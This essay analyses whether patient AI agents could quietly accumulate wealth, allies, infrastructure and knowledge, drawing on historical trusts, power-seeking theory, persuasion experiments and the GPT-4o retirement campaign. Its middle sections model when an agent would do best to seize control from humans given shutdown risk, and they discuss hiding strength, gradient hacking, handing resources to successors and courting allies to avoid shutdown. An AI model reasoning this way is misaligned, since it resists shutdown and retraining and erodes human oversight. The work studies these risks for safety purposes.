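Ramsey's thrifty families stop saving once they reach bliss. In June 2026, Patel, Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed whether today's rich or future AI agents have any such stopping point. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas argued that people do become satiated, since many pursue wealth for admiration and the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. Satiation would also lower returns, because there is less to gain from building machines if people stop wanting more of what they produce. The rich would then spend more and invest less.

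Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough. He gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his shares in Meta into income and spend it, but prefers to let the company build more data centres. If even a handful of people or AI agents always wanted more, their part of the economy would outgrow the rest, and in time their preferences would largely determine what the economy produced. Patel also expected a kind of natural selection among AI agents and the firms that use them, since the ones that grow become more common.

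Imas agreed that someone who wanted accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel described. He thought human preferences rarely work that way, but he had no answer to the point about exceptions. Trammell added that such people already exist. He thought that what economists call dissipation shocks, as when heirs squander a fortune or a foundation spends it, have kept them from taking over the economy. He also mentioned people who want wealth for political or religious influence and may never have enough because their opponents keep spending too.

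Satiation would thus work well as a defence against an agent that wanted only to finish some limited project, but it is weak against one whose goals could always use more resources. Patel's selection argument holds even if greedy agents are not typical, as long as they keep what they earn for a long time. If everyone earns the same return, differences in saving limit how fast selection can happen, and the earlier figures suggest that it could take centuries.

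### Fortunes with nobody to spend them

There may be faint signs of patient people prevailing in the very long run. Stefanski and Trew (2019) note that the real return on safe investments has declined over millennia and attribute this to the spread of patient families, who tend to have more children. Even if they are right, patience has spread through whole populations, and no single family has come close to owning everything.

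Heirs are an obvious reason why the most patient owner doesn't end up with everything. Patel observed that the children of people who built great fortunes often fail to grow their wealth even as fast as the economy. Extravagance is only part of his explanation. A century ago there were no index funds, and a family that missed the few companies responsible for most later growth would have seen its wealth stagnate. A legal rule called the fee tail once kept land in the family by preventing any one heir from selling it, but Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago.

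Trusts that reinvest their income for generations are the nearest human equivalent of a patient agent, because a trust can keep money away from impatient heirs altogether. The best-known examples are not a random sample, since people remember them for their ambition or their failure, but they show what can happen to a fortune when nobody is allowed to spend it.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married craftsmen who had completed an apprenticeship, and then lend out the repayments. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He expected that remainder to grow to £4,061,000, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. He admitted that he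 might be flattering himself in expecting the plan to run for so long without interruption.

After a century, Boston had about $391,000 and Philadelphia about $90,000, while Franklin's target was worth about $580,000. That works out to yearly growth of 4.6% in Boston and 3.1% in Philadelphia, and the difference of 1.5 percentage points left Boston with more than four times as much. When the funds came due in 1990, Boston had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million.

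Nobody raided the money, but some borrowers failed to repay, and fewer young craftsmen qualified for loans as factories replaced workshops. Boston's managers put much of their fund into a life insurance company that paid steady interest, while Philadelphia's kept more of theirs in loans. The first payout, which Franklin's instructions required, removed a large part of the capital halfway through. Unlike Franklin, an AI agent could change a plan that had stopped working. Still, both funds lasted 200 years, and each grew several hundredfold before inflation, even after paying for public projects.

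Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, alarmed people much more. He left about £100,000 to his wife and children and put the rest, some £600,000 or more, into a trust. His trustees were to reinvest all the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and then divide the fortune among the senior male descendants of his three sons. Some contemporaries calculated that the trust might grow to £140 million, which they considered a danger to the country.

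Thellusson's family challenged the will, but the courts upheld it in 1799 and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. The last of the grandsons died in 1856. By then, £600,000 growing at 5% a year would have become more than £10 million. But after another lawsuit over who should inherit, the heirs received a comparatively small fortune. Popular accounts blame legal costs and mismanagement. The will also required the trustees to buy land, which was safe and prestigious but usually paid less than 5%.

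Parliament acted on a forecast that Thellusson's trust would produce vast wealth, which turned out to be badly wrong. The Accumulations Act 1800 prevented new trusts from reinvesting their income for more than a limited period, such as the lifetime of the person who set up the trust or 21 years after that person's death. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, but it stopped anyone in England from copying him for two centuries.

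In the middle of the twentieth century, the American lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put a few million dollars into a series of trusts, most of which were to reinvest nearly all their income for 500 to 1,000 years. The money would then go to Pennsylvania, and Holdeen hoped it would pay for the state's government and make taxes unnecessary. At 4% a year, one million dollars grows to about $330 trillion in 500 years, which is more than half of the world's personal wealth today.

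The tax authorities disputed Holdeen's arrangements for years. In the 1970s, within a decade or so of his death, Pennsylvania's courts found the planned centuries of accumulation unreasonable. They ordered the trustees to pay the income each year to the Unitarian Universalists, a religious body to which Holdeen had meant to give only a small part of it. The trusts were not yet large enough to threaten anyone, but their projected growth counted against them, as it had with Thellusson. Holdeen's trust deeds made his intentions plain, whereas an agent that reinvested its profits as an ordinary company does would give a court much less to object to.

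Laws against accumulation have since weakened. England abolished its limits for most new private trusts in 2009 but kept one for charities. South Dakota has allowed private trusts to last forever since 1983. American foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year. At a 7% return, this limits a foundation's growth to about 1.7% a year, well below the recent growth of world wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that such a rule would do little to limit growth if automation pushed returns far above 5%.

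The medieval Church came closer than any of these trusts to being an owner that never dies. By the thirteenth century it held perhaps a quarter to a third of the land in England, mostly through gifts, and it seldom sold any. Lords resented this because they collected payments when a tenant died or left a child as heir, and they lost those payments when a monastery held the land. Edward I's Statutes of Mortmain ("dead hand") of 1279 and 1290 prohibited further transfers of land to the Church without the king's permission.

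The statutes slowed the growth of Church land without ending it. Kings sold licences, and donors evaded the law by giving land to friends who held it for a monastery's benefit, until Parliament closed that loophole in 1391. The monasteries' existing land was safe for another century and a half. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed some 800 religious houses and took their property, and the Crown soon sold much of the land to private buyers.

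## Would an AI agent choose to wait and accumulate?

Franklin and Thellusson chose to tie up their money for generations. An AI agent would have to make a similar choice, and one built to answer customers' emails has no obvious reason to care what happens in 2060. The argument from patience applies only to an agent that prefers a large reward decades away to a small one now, and that expects to do better by waiting than by trying to seize what it wants at once.

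### Why resources help with almost any goal

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith argued that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. Money, computing power, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence all add options. He gave the example of an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, because these affected who could see whom.

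People don't always behave like this. Most would accept a billion dollars if it took no effort, but few try to build a company worth that much. Carlsmith explains this by proposing that people seek power when it takes little enough effort and sacrifice. Patience makes some kinds of power easy to get, since an agent that reinvests its income has little to do from one year to the next. Its main sacrifice is that it can't use the money in the meantime.

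That sacrifice makes sense only if the agent cares about the distant future. In a later essay, Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for dangerous power-seeking, because an agent needs time both to get power and to use it. An agent that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have time for neither. One that helps a company grow over five years has more time, but money growing at 7% a year gains only 40% over that period, so an agent that relies on ordinary returns needs a horizon of decades.

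Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for agents with unlimited time horizons. Some ordinary jobs, such as managing a retirement portfolio, do call for long horizons, and an agent could also acquire one by accident. For example, if its developers train it to avoid causing harm, it may come to care about harm no matter how far in the future. Carlsmith also requires an agent to behave coherently enough to carry out its plan, which is much harder over thirty years than over ten minutes.

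### How patience changes the best move

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave these ideas a mathematical form. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome can expect a reward of 1/2, and one that can pick the best of n outcomes can expect n/(n + 1). By this definition, an agent with more outcomes to choose from has more power.

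Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, most goals also make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because a shut-down agent has only one outcome left. They also suggested, but did not prove, that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

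The move that gains an agent the most power depends on its discount factor, as Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, showed. With a factor near 0, an agent gains most by going wherever it will have the most choices at the very next step. With a factor near 1, the choices it will have in the long run matter more. Suppose situation A offers an immediate choice among three permanent outcomes, while situation B forces the agent through one fixed step before a choice among ten. If d is the discount factor, the agent's power is 3/4 in A, and in B it is

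(1 − d) × 1/2 + d × 10/11

B gives more power when d is above about 0.61. Saving is like B because the saver gains little at first but has a much wider choice later.

In Turner's setting, if the discount factor is exactly 1 and the agent can stay where it is, no move gives it more power than staying, because anything it could reach by moving now it could also reach by moving later. A perfectly patient agent therefore has no need to start accumulating at any particular time. Real agents have more reason to hurry, since opportunities disappear and people may shut them down.

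### What the theory can predict

These results describe agents with arbitrary goals, and it is unclear how well they apply to any actual agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that the theory contains some truth but may often fail to predict behaviour. The theory is strongest for resources that improve an agent's chances whatever its goal, as money, energy and computing power roughly do. Almost any agent that maximises its expected success would choose more of such a resource over less, if getting more required no sacrifice.

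Most real choices involve giving something up, so the best option depends on the agent's goals. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. An agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If it finds nine outcomes good and one terrible, it should rule out the terrible one, which guarantees a good result. Boosting a good outcome would leave it with a 92% chance of a good result. If it likes just one outcome, it should boost that one, which gives it a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore can't predict its choice by working out which option gives it more power.

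Tarsney found that predictions about power-seeking are more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any goal. They are much weaker in a world of many powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. A slowed agent with $1 million faces the second situation. According to the theory, it has a reason to take easy gains, but the theory doesn't predict whether it would give up other things it wants for a fortune it might have in a century.

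*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) is more critical. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

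He also doubts that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support the last of these claims. The theorems concern shutdown, and their link to resources is only a conjecture. They also rely on counting outcomes, which can lead to strange conclusions. If engineers replaced an agent's "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which it could only count sheep, the same counting would imply that most goals favour entering the network and staying there forever. If a sophisticated agent would not enter the network for this reason, as Thorstad suspects, then counting outcomes is also a poor guide to whether it would resist being switched off.

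His last objection is that the theorems cover every way of reassigning rewards among outcomes, whereas developers train agents towards particular values. Similarly, most conceivable rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime, but that person was never likely to end up with those rearranged values.

These are good objections to using the theorems as forecasts. They weaken the case for patient accumulation less, at least in its early stages, because saving, unlike robbing a bank, is something many people with scruples do, for example by paying into a pension. Companies will also ask agents to make money, and an agent with those instructions will try to accumulate whether or not most other conceivable agents would. Thorstad's doubts apply more strongly to the later stages, when an agent would have to keep wanting more at serious cost to people.

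### How patient are language models?

Researchers have started to measure how language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, trade present rewards against future ones. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire that offers a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Economists often fit answers of this kind with a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward D days away keeps this share of its value:

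1 / (1 + kD)

A higher k means less patience. People score about 0.013, and the models scored three to eight times lower.

This is still very impatient by the standards of the argument. A reward a year away keeps about 17% of its value at the human score and roughly 39% to 63% at the models' scores, compared with 99% for an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.99. The questionnaire's delays run only to about six months, so these yearly figures are extrapolations and are not a sound basis for predicting behaviour over decades.

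Hyperbolic discounting would also make a long plan hard to keep. For example, an agent with a k of 0.005 might be offered $100 on a certain day or $120 sixty days later. A year in advance, it prefers the $120, but when the day comes, it prefers the $100. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported a hyperbolic curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. It interpreted the curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future, since hyperbolic curves flatten out at long delays. But an agent with such a curve may repeatedly plan to save and then change its mind when the time comes.

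Many models don't have a consistent discount curve. *Utility Engineering* left such models out of its main analysis. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several built to reason at length, did not respond to delays and amounts in the orderly way discounting implies. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made one small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

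Another test measured whether models could take a deadline into account. The models were told they needed money within one to five years, then chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, which would arrive too late. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, got 95% to 100% right. Models seem to get better at reasoning about long delays as they become more capable in general, so the inconsistency of small models is weak evidence about future agents.

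It is also unclear whose preferences these tests measure. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model wrote that it had no preference of its own and had estimated how an impatient person would answer. Models' explanations of their own answers aren't always correct, but this one is plausible for a system trained on human writing. An agent that spends months being rewarded for long-term profit might behave quite differently.

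Developers may be able to set a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied its odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. They could also shift it toward short-term answers. If this works on larger models, a regulator worried about patient agents could require short planning horizons as well as slow computation, though a company that wanted an agent to manage pensions would have a reason to object, since that work requires long-term planning.

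### Seizing control now or never

Even a very patient agent might decide not to wait, because people could shut it down first. Saklakov (2026) modelled this choice in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. His agent earns one unit of reward per period while it runs. While it stays under human control, people shut it down with probability p in each period. It can end that risk at any time by seizing control, which carries a one-off penalty C.

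Like the chance of death for a human saver, the chance of shutdown works like impatience. It lowers the agent's effective discount factor from d to d(1 − p). Staying under human control is worth

1 / (1 − d(1 − p))

and seizing control immediately is worth

d / (1 − d) − C

With d = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying is worth about 50 periods of reward and seizing control is worth 99 − C. The agent should therefore seize control if C is less than about 49 periods of reward. For a less patient agent, with d = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the limit is 3.7. In this model, patience makes an agent more dangerous immediately, because it has more future reward to protect.

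That result follows from assuming that seizing control always succeeds and that waiting never makes it easier or reduces the resources it requires. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the agent grew more capable over time. Patient accumulation depends on that possibility. An agent with $1 million and a speed limit would almost certainly fail if it tried to seize control today, so it accumulates to improve its position.

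Suppose we change the model slightly, so that the agent gives up no reward by trying to seize control, but the attempt can fail, and failure ends all its rewards. With d = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an agent whose chance of success never improves should try only if that chance is above about 51%. If the chance instead starts at 10% and rises by 2 percentage points every period, the agent does best to wait 45 periods, until success is certain. That plan is worth about 70 periods of reward, compared with 50 for never trying and 10 for trying at once.

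The best plan changes when shutdown is more likely:

| Chance of shutdown per period | Best time to try | Odds of success at that time | Chance that the agent ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | after 45 periods | 100% | 64% |
| 10% | after 8 periods | 26% | 11% |
| 40% | immediately | 10% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds more widely. A higher risk of shutdown makes the agent act sooner and with worse odds. Raising that risk from 1% to 10% greatly reduces the chance that people lose control, but raising it to 40% hardly reduces the chance further. This is because the agent always makes an attempt at 40%, whereas at 10% people shut it down more than half the time before it tries.

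Saklakov also argues that no stable peace is possible if an agent would lose nothing by seizing control, because people who understand its incentives will shut it down first. An agent whose odds of success improve over time could be harmless for years and then reach that point without any change in its goals. People who foresaw this would want to act before it did, and the agent would have a reason to hide how strong it was becoming.

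### Why waiting may cost too much

Besides shutdown, retraining or abandonment can ruin a patient plan. Developers retrain models, which may change an agent's goals, intentionally or not. Judged by the agent's current goals, a version with different goals may be no better than no agent at all. Its developers may also abandon it because a competitor has a better model or a new chief executive has other priorities.

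Replacement by newer models is probably the most serious of these risks now. AI companies release new models every few months and retire old ones within a few years. If an agent has a 40% chance of being replaced each year and cares only about what it achieves itself, staying under human control is worth only about 2.5 years of reward to it. Such an agent has little reason to begin a thirty-year plan. If it wants power badly enough, it has a reason to seek power early, while it is still weak.

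Early attempts would have one benefit, since people could defeat them more easily and learn from them. But this account assumes that an agent can judge its own prospects well. An agent barely capable of an attempt might be overconfident and make one far too soon, or it might wait when it had no chance of surviving. More capable agents would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

Goals might survive retraining better than this argument assumes. If an agent behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit later, its real goal has little effect on its score, so training does little to change that goal. Training also does little to preserve it, so the goal could drift by accident. An agent might try to protect its goal by influencing its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but that may be harder than making money. An agent with no stable goals would not mind such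 changes and would have no reason to rebel early, but it would also have no reason to save for decades.

The agent itself may not need to survive, either. Carlsmith points out that the usual reasons for self-preservation extend to copies, modified versions and later models whose objectives are similar enough. An agent could leave its money and contacts to such a successor. Suppose the yearly chance of replacement is 40%, but each successor preserves 95% of what the agent values. The expected loss is then only 2% a year, and with the improving odds used in the table, the agent would again wait 45 years. On average, though, only about 40% of what it originally valued would be left by then.

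The remaining reply is that an agent can do more than attack or do nothing. It can trade, negotiate, ask for legal rights and try to persuade people that its aims are worth supporting. For an agent much weaker than the rest of the world combined, these will usually be better than a doomed attempt to take over. In the framework of Carlsmith's later essay, an agent weighs its best forbidden option against its best permitted one, considering how much it values success, how much it dislikes the means, how likely it is to fail and how bad failure would be. Lawful saving is a permitted option, so an agent could choose it even if it had strong scruples or greatly feared getting caught.

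Trade can also make waiting safer for an agent by reducing its risk of being shut down. In Saklakov's model with d = 0.99, cutting the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period raises the value of staying under human control from about 50 to 91. Seizing control is worth at most 99, so the agent would no longer attempt it if doing so meant giving up more than 8 periods of reward. An agent could achieve such a cut by becoming useful to people who would object to its shutdown. It would then have much less reason to seize control, but it would also have gained the kind of influence that a speed limit is supposed to prevent.

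## Can infrastructure, allies and knowledge grow the way money does?

A patient agent could gain influence through infrastructure as well as money. Yampolskiy argues that a highly advanced AI with hostile aims could spend decades making itself part of telecommunications, power grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains. People would accept it because it made life easier and more prosperous. It would run little risk while it waited, and by the time it acted, people would depend on it too heavily to resist. He thinks even decades might seem unimportant to an AI that does not age.

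The argument depends on several assumptions. Yampolskiy has a superintelligence in mind, and a slowed agent may not be one. His AI also has to keep the same goals for decades, which is doubtful given how often today's systems are retrained and replaced. People have to hand over control to this system rather than to its competitors. Most importantly, trust and dependence have to last, so that the AI still has in its third decade what it gained in its first.

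### Growth against decay

Money in a fund compounds. Other assets may not, and some of them wear away. Suppose an agent wins 100 allies a year by its own efforts, meaning people or organisations willing to help or defend it, and a fifth of its allies drift away each year. The total levels off at 500, because at that point the agent loses 100 a year as well. If every ten allies also bring in one new ally a year, the total levels off at 1,000. In general, an agent that adds s a year, to a stock that grows by a share g and decays by a larger share δ, ends up with

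s / (δ − g)

The stock compounds only if g is larger than δ, which here means that allies recruit others faster than they leave.

Slowness does more lasting damage to an asset that levels off than to one that compounds. An investor who saves a tenth as much falls behind by a fixed number of years. But if allies recruit nobody, an agent that wins 10 a year instead of 100 levels off at 50 allies instead of 500, and waiting longer doesn't close the gap.

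### Infrastructure and the cost of leaving

Infrastructure means the systems that other people's work runs on, such as a payment network or the software that schedules a hospital's operations. Its profits can pay for expansion, but that is money compounding again. Infrastructure also becomes harder to leave the longer people use it, because staff learn how it works, connect other systems to it and stop maintaining the alternatives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in human skill at that task, which makes the takeover more likely. A hospital that expects software to do its scheduling will train fewer schedulers, and after ten years it may have nobody to do the work if it cancels the contract.

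Building up infrastructure, allies and knowledge requires little fast thinking. Anyone building a data centre has to wait for permits, builders and a grid connection, and a hospital may take a year to choose a supplier. A speed limit matters more if the agent must answer every customer itself, because the limit then restricts how many the agent can serve. The agent could avoid that by owning systems that run on ordinary software and human staff, as most infrastructure does now.

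Upkeep is a bigger problem. If equipment lasts 20 years, the owner has to replace about 5% of it a year, so a network that earns 12% before replacement costs can grow by 7%. Albrecht considered a 30% yearly loss of value plausible for the most advanced AI hardware, and at that rate the same network would shrink by 18% a year. Upkeep also takes engineers, spare parts and electricity, so the owner depends on its suppliers in much the same way that customers depend on it.

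A customer's dependence gives the system's owner limited power. Suppose a company would have to spend $1 million to replace the agent's system. If it can borrow at 7%, it gains by leaving once staying costs it more than $70,000 a year, in high prices or unwelcome demands. An agent that supplied a power grid would have far more leverage, since replacing the system might take years and a day without it could be disastrous. Growth in customers is also limited, because a network that already serves everyone in a country can grow only as fast as the population.

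### Allies at a human pace

Trust is the asset for which slow thinking matters least. A lender wants to see years of repayments and a customer wants to see orders arrive, and neither record can build up faster than the calendar allows. An old rule of probability, due to the French mathematician Laplace, gives a rough idea of how a record produces trust. Someone who begins with no idea how reliable a supplier is, and then sees n deliveries arrive on time without a failure, should put the chance that the next one is on time at

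(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With monthly deliveries, that is about 93% after one year and 98% after five. So trust in a single relationship doesn't compound, because most of it comes early. Years of small deliveries are also weak evidence of how a supplier would behave if it could gain a fortune by cheating.

The number of allies can compound for a while, because satisfied customers recommend a supplier to others. But an agent also loses allies who still trust it. When a manager who relied on the agent retires or changes jobs, the agent has to win over a successor who has never heard of it. Over decades, most of the agent's relationships with people will end this way.

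### What a slow persuader loses

An agent might also win people over by talking to them, and experiments have measured some rates at which this kind of influence grows and decays. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

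One version of the AI was close to a slowed agent. Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' typical pace and length, about 90 seconds and 50 words per reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 words in less than a second. Over 1,396 conversations, the restricted AI moved opinions by about 9.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the unrestricted one. The restricted AI did as well as the debaters did after two four-hour coaching sessions.

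Slower, shorter replies therefore reduced the AI's effect by about 30%, but it was still as persuasive as some of the best human persuaders. Slowness alone may have reduced the effect by less. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how much it persuaded people. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects, but an agent that thinks slowly could still write a long letter by taking ten minutes over it.

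A speed limit would also restrict how many people an agent could talk to, though Aguirre's cap would hardly restrict it. A conversation with six replies of 294 words each requires the agent to write about 2,350 tokens. A model that uses 280 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, could write enough for about 6.6 billion such conversations a day at Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, it could write enough for about 66,000. Reading and planning would lower both numbers. Even so, 66,000 a day is about 24 million a year, whereas the canvassers in the experiments had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

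### How fast opinions drift back

These gains fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month, so much of the loss may come early.

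A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months averages about 17% a month. At that rate, someone who had one such conversation a year would begin each new one with only about 1.4 points left from all the earlier ones. Monthly conversations would build up to more than 70 points if each had its full effect, but that is hardly possible because few people have that far to move. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, and how far a patient agent could persuade people depends heavily on the answer.

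Changes in behaviour may be harder to sustain than changes in opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour straight after a conversation. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

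*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment closest to slow influence. Over eight weeks, the researchers studied 3,160 people who were given a chatbot to use. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

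A gain of one point every eight weeks would add up to 6 or 7 points a year if none of it faded. If 17% faded each month, the total would level off at a little over 3 points. This estimate combines two quite different experiments, and eight weeks is short compared with the decades that Yampolskiy imagines. But it counts against the idea that influence simply builds up in the background. Fifteen minutes of someone's full attention seems to influence them far more than months of passing remarks.

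Attention is scarce outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, an agent that spent $1 million would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people, many of whom would presumably return to their earlier views within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found none. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

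People can also resent attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in both the United States and Britain considered political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it was meant to persuade.

All of this evidence involves strangers or a chatbot that was new to its users, whereas a patient agent would spend its time becoming a trusted adviser. Someone who has relied on an adviser for ten years asks for its opinion, and so gives it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. No experiment has measured how far people would follow an AI they had trusted for years.

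### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The nearest thing to such evidence is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a popular model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When it announced a final retirement date, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

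Users' support came from both practical dependence and affection. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from their #keep4o campaign. It found signs of a personal bond, such as companionship, in 402 posts (27%). Some users complained that the change had broken working methods they had carefully tuned. Only 93 posts expressed both a practical need and a personal bond, so these may be largely separate sources of support.

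Users also acted together. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and counted 6,262 about collective action. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users built their own versions of the model. GPT-4o acquired these defenders in little more than a year as a by-product of being pleasant and useful, and, as far as anyone knows, without any plan to win them.

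A small, devoted group of users delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but could not prevent it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it, according to Techzine. A model with fewer admirers might have lasted longer if more hospitals had depended on it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first removal, suggested that companies may keep systems people are attached to for longer than makes technical sense. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern because it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement.

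The episode also suggests that an agent might not be able to leave its allies to a successor. Users called the newer models cold and robotic, and their loyalty to GPT-4o turned into hostility towards its replacement. An agent can transfer a bank account to a later version of itself, but people decide for themselves whether to trust the new version.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, since a researcher who understands a field can ask better questions. Whether this makes it compound depends on how strong the effect is. Economists who study growth often suppose that someone with a stock of knowledge A adds

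θA^φ

to it each year, where θ measures research effort and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps. If φ is 1, knowledge grows like money. If it is 0, existing knowledge doesn't help at all and the stock grows by the same amount every year. The table starts with a stock of 1 and sets θ at 0.07. Its last column shows where growth stops if 2% of the stock goes out of date each year.

| φ | Stock after 30 years | Stock after 100 years | Limit with 2% going out of date |
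|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 1,097 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 20 | 12 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 8 | 3.5 |

The three cases are fairly similar early on, but over a century only the first grows like a fortune. Slow thinking can do a lot of damage in the middle case. If research depended entirely on speed of thought, a tenfold slowdown would cut θ to 0.007 and lower the limit a hundredfold, to about 0.12, so the agent would in effect forget most of what it started with. If experiments set the pace, as in Luuk's physical setting, θ would hardly change and the agent would lose little.

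Experience in persuasion seems to have sharply diminishing returns. The professional canvassers studied by Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by 6.9 points. Amateurs who had done well in an online tournament, after practicing in about 13 conversations each, moved them by 7.2. The canvassers were used to raising money, so arguing about policy by text may not have shown them at their best. But the debaters improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance, after coaching that let them study the AI that had beaten them and see which of their own conversations had worked.

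An agent that is slow at research can avoid falling far behind by reading what others publish, but this gives it no advantage because everyone else can read the same work. An advantage has to come from private knowledge, such as how a particular factory runs or what a particular client worries about. An agent gains this knowledge by being there for years, and thinking faster would not help much. This knowledge stops being useful when the factory closes or the client retires, and the amount to learn about one factory is limited.

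An agent can write down its knowledge and pass it to a copy or successor to use immediately, which it can't do with trust. But if its developers delete the files, the agent may lose decades of work within hours.

### Power that nobody accumulates

GPT-4o gained defenders without a plan to do so, and some researchers think AI systems could take over much of society's decision-making in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers can strike, consumers can shop elsewhere, and governments that depend on income tax have a reason to keep taxpayers content. If AI does the work, these forms of influence weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.
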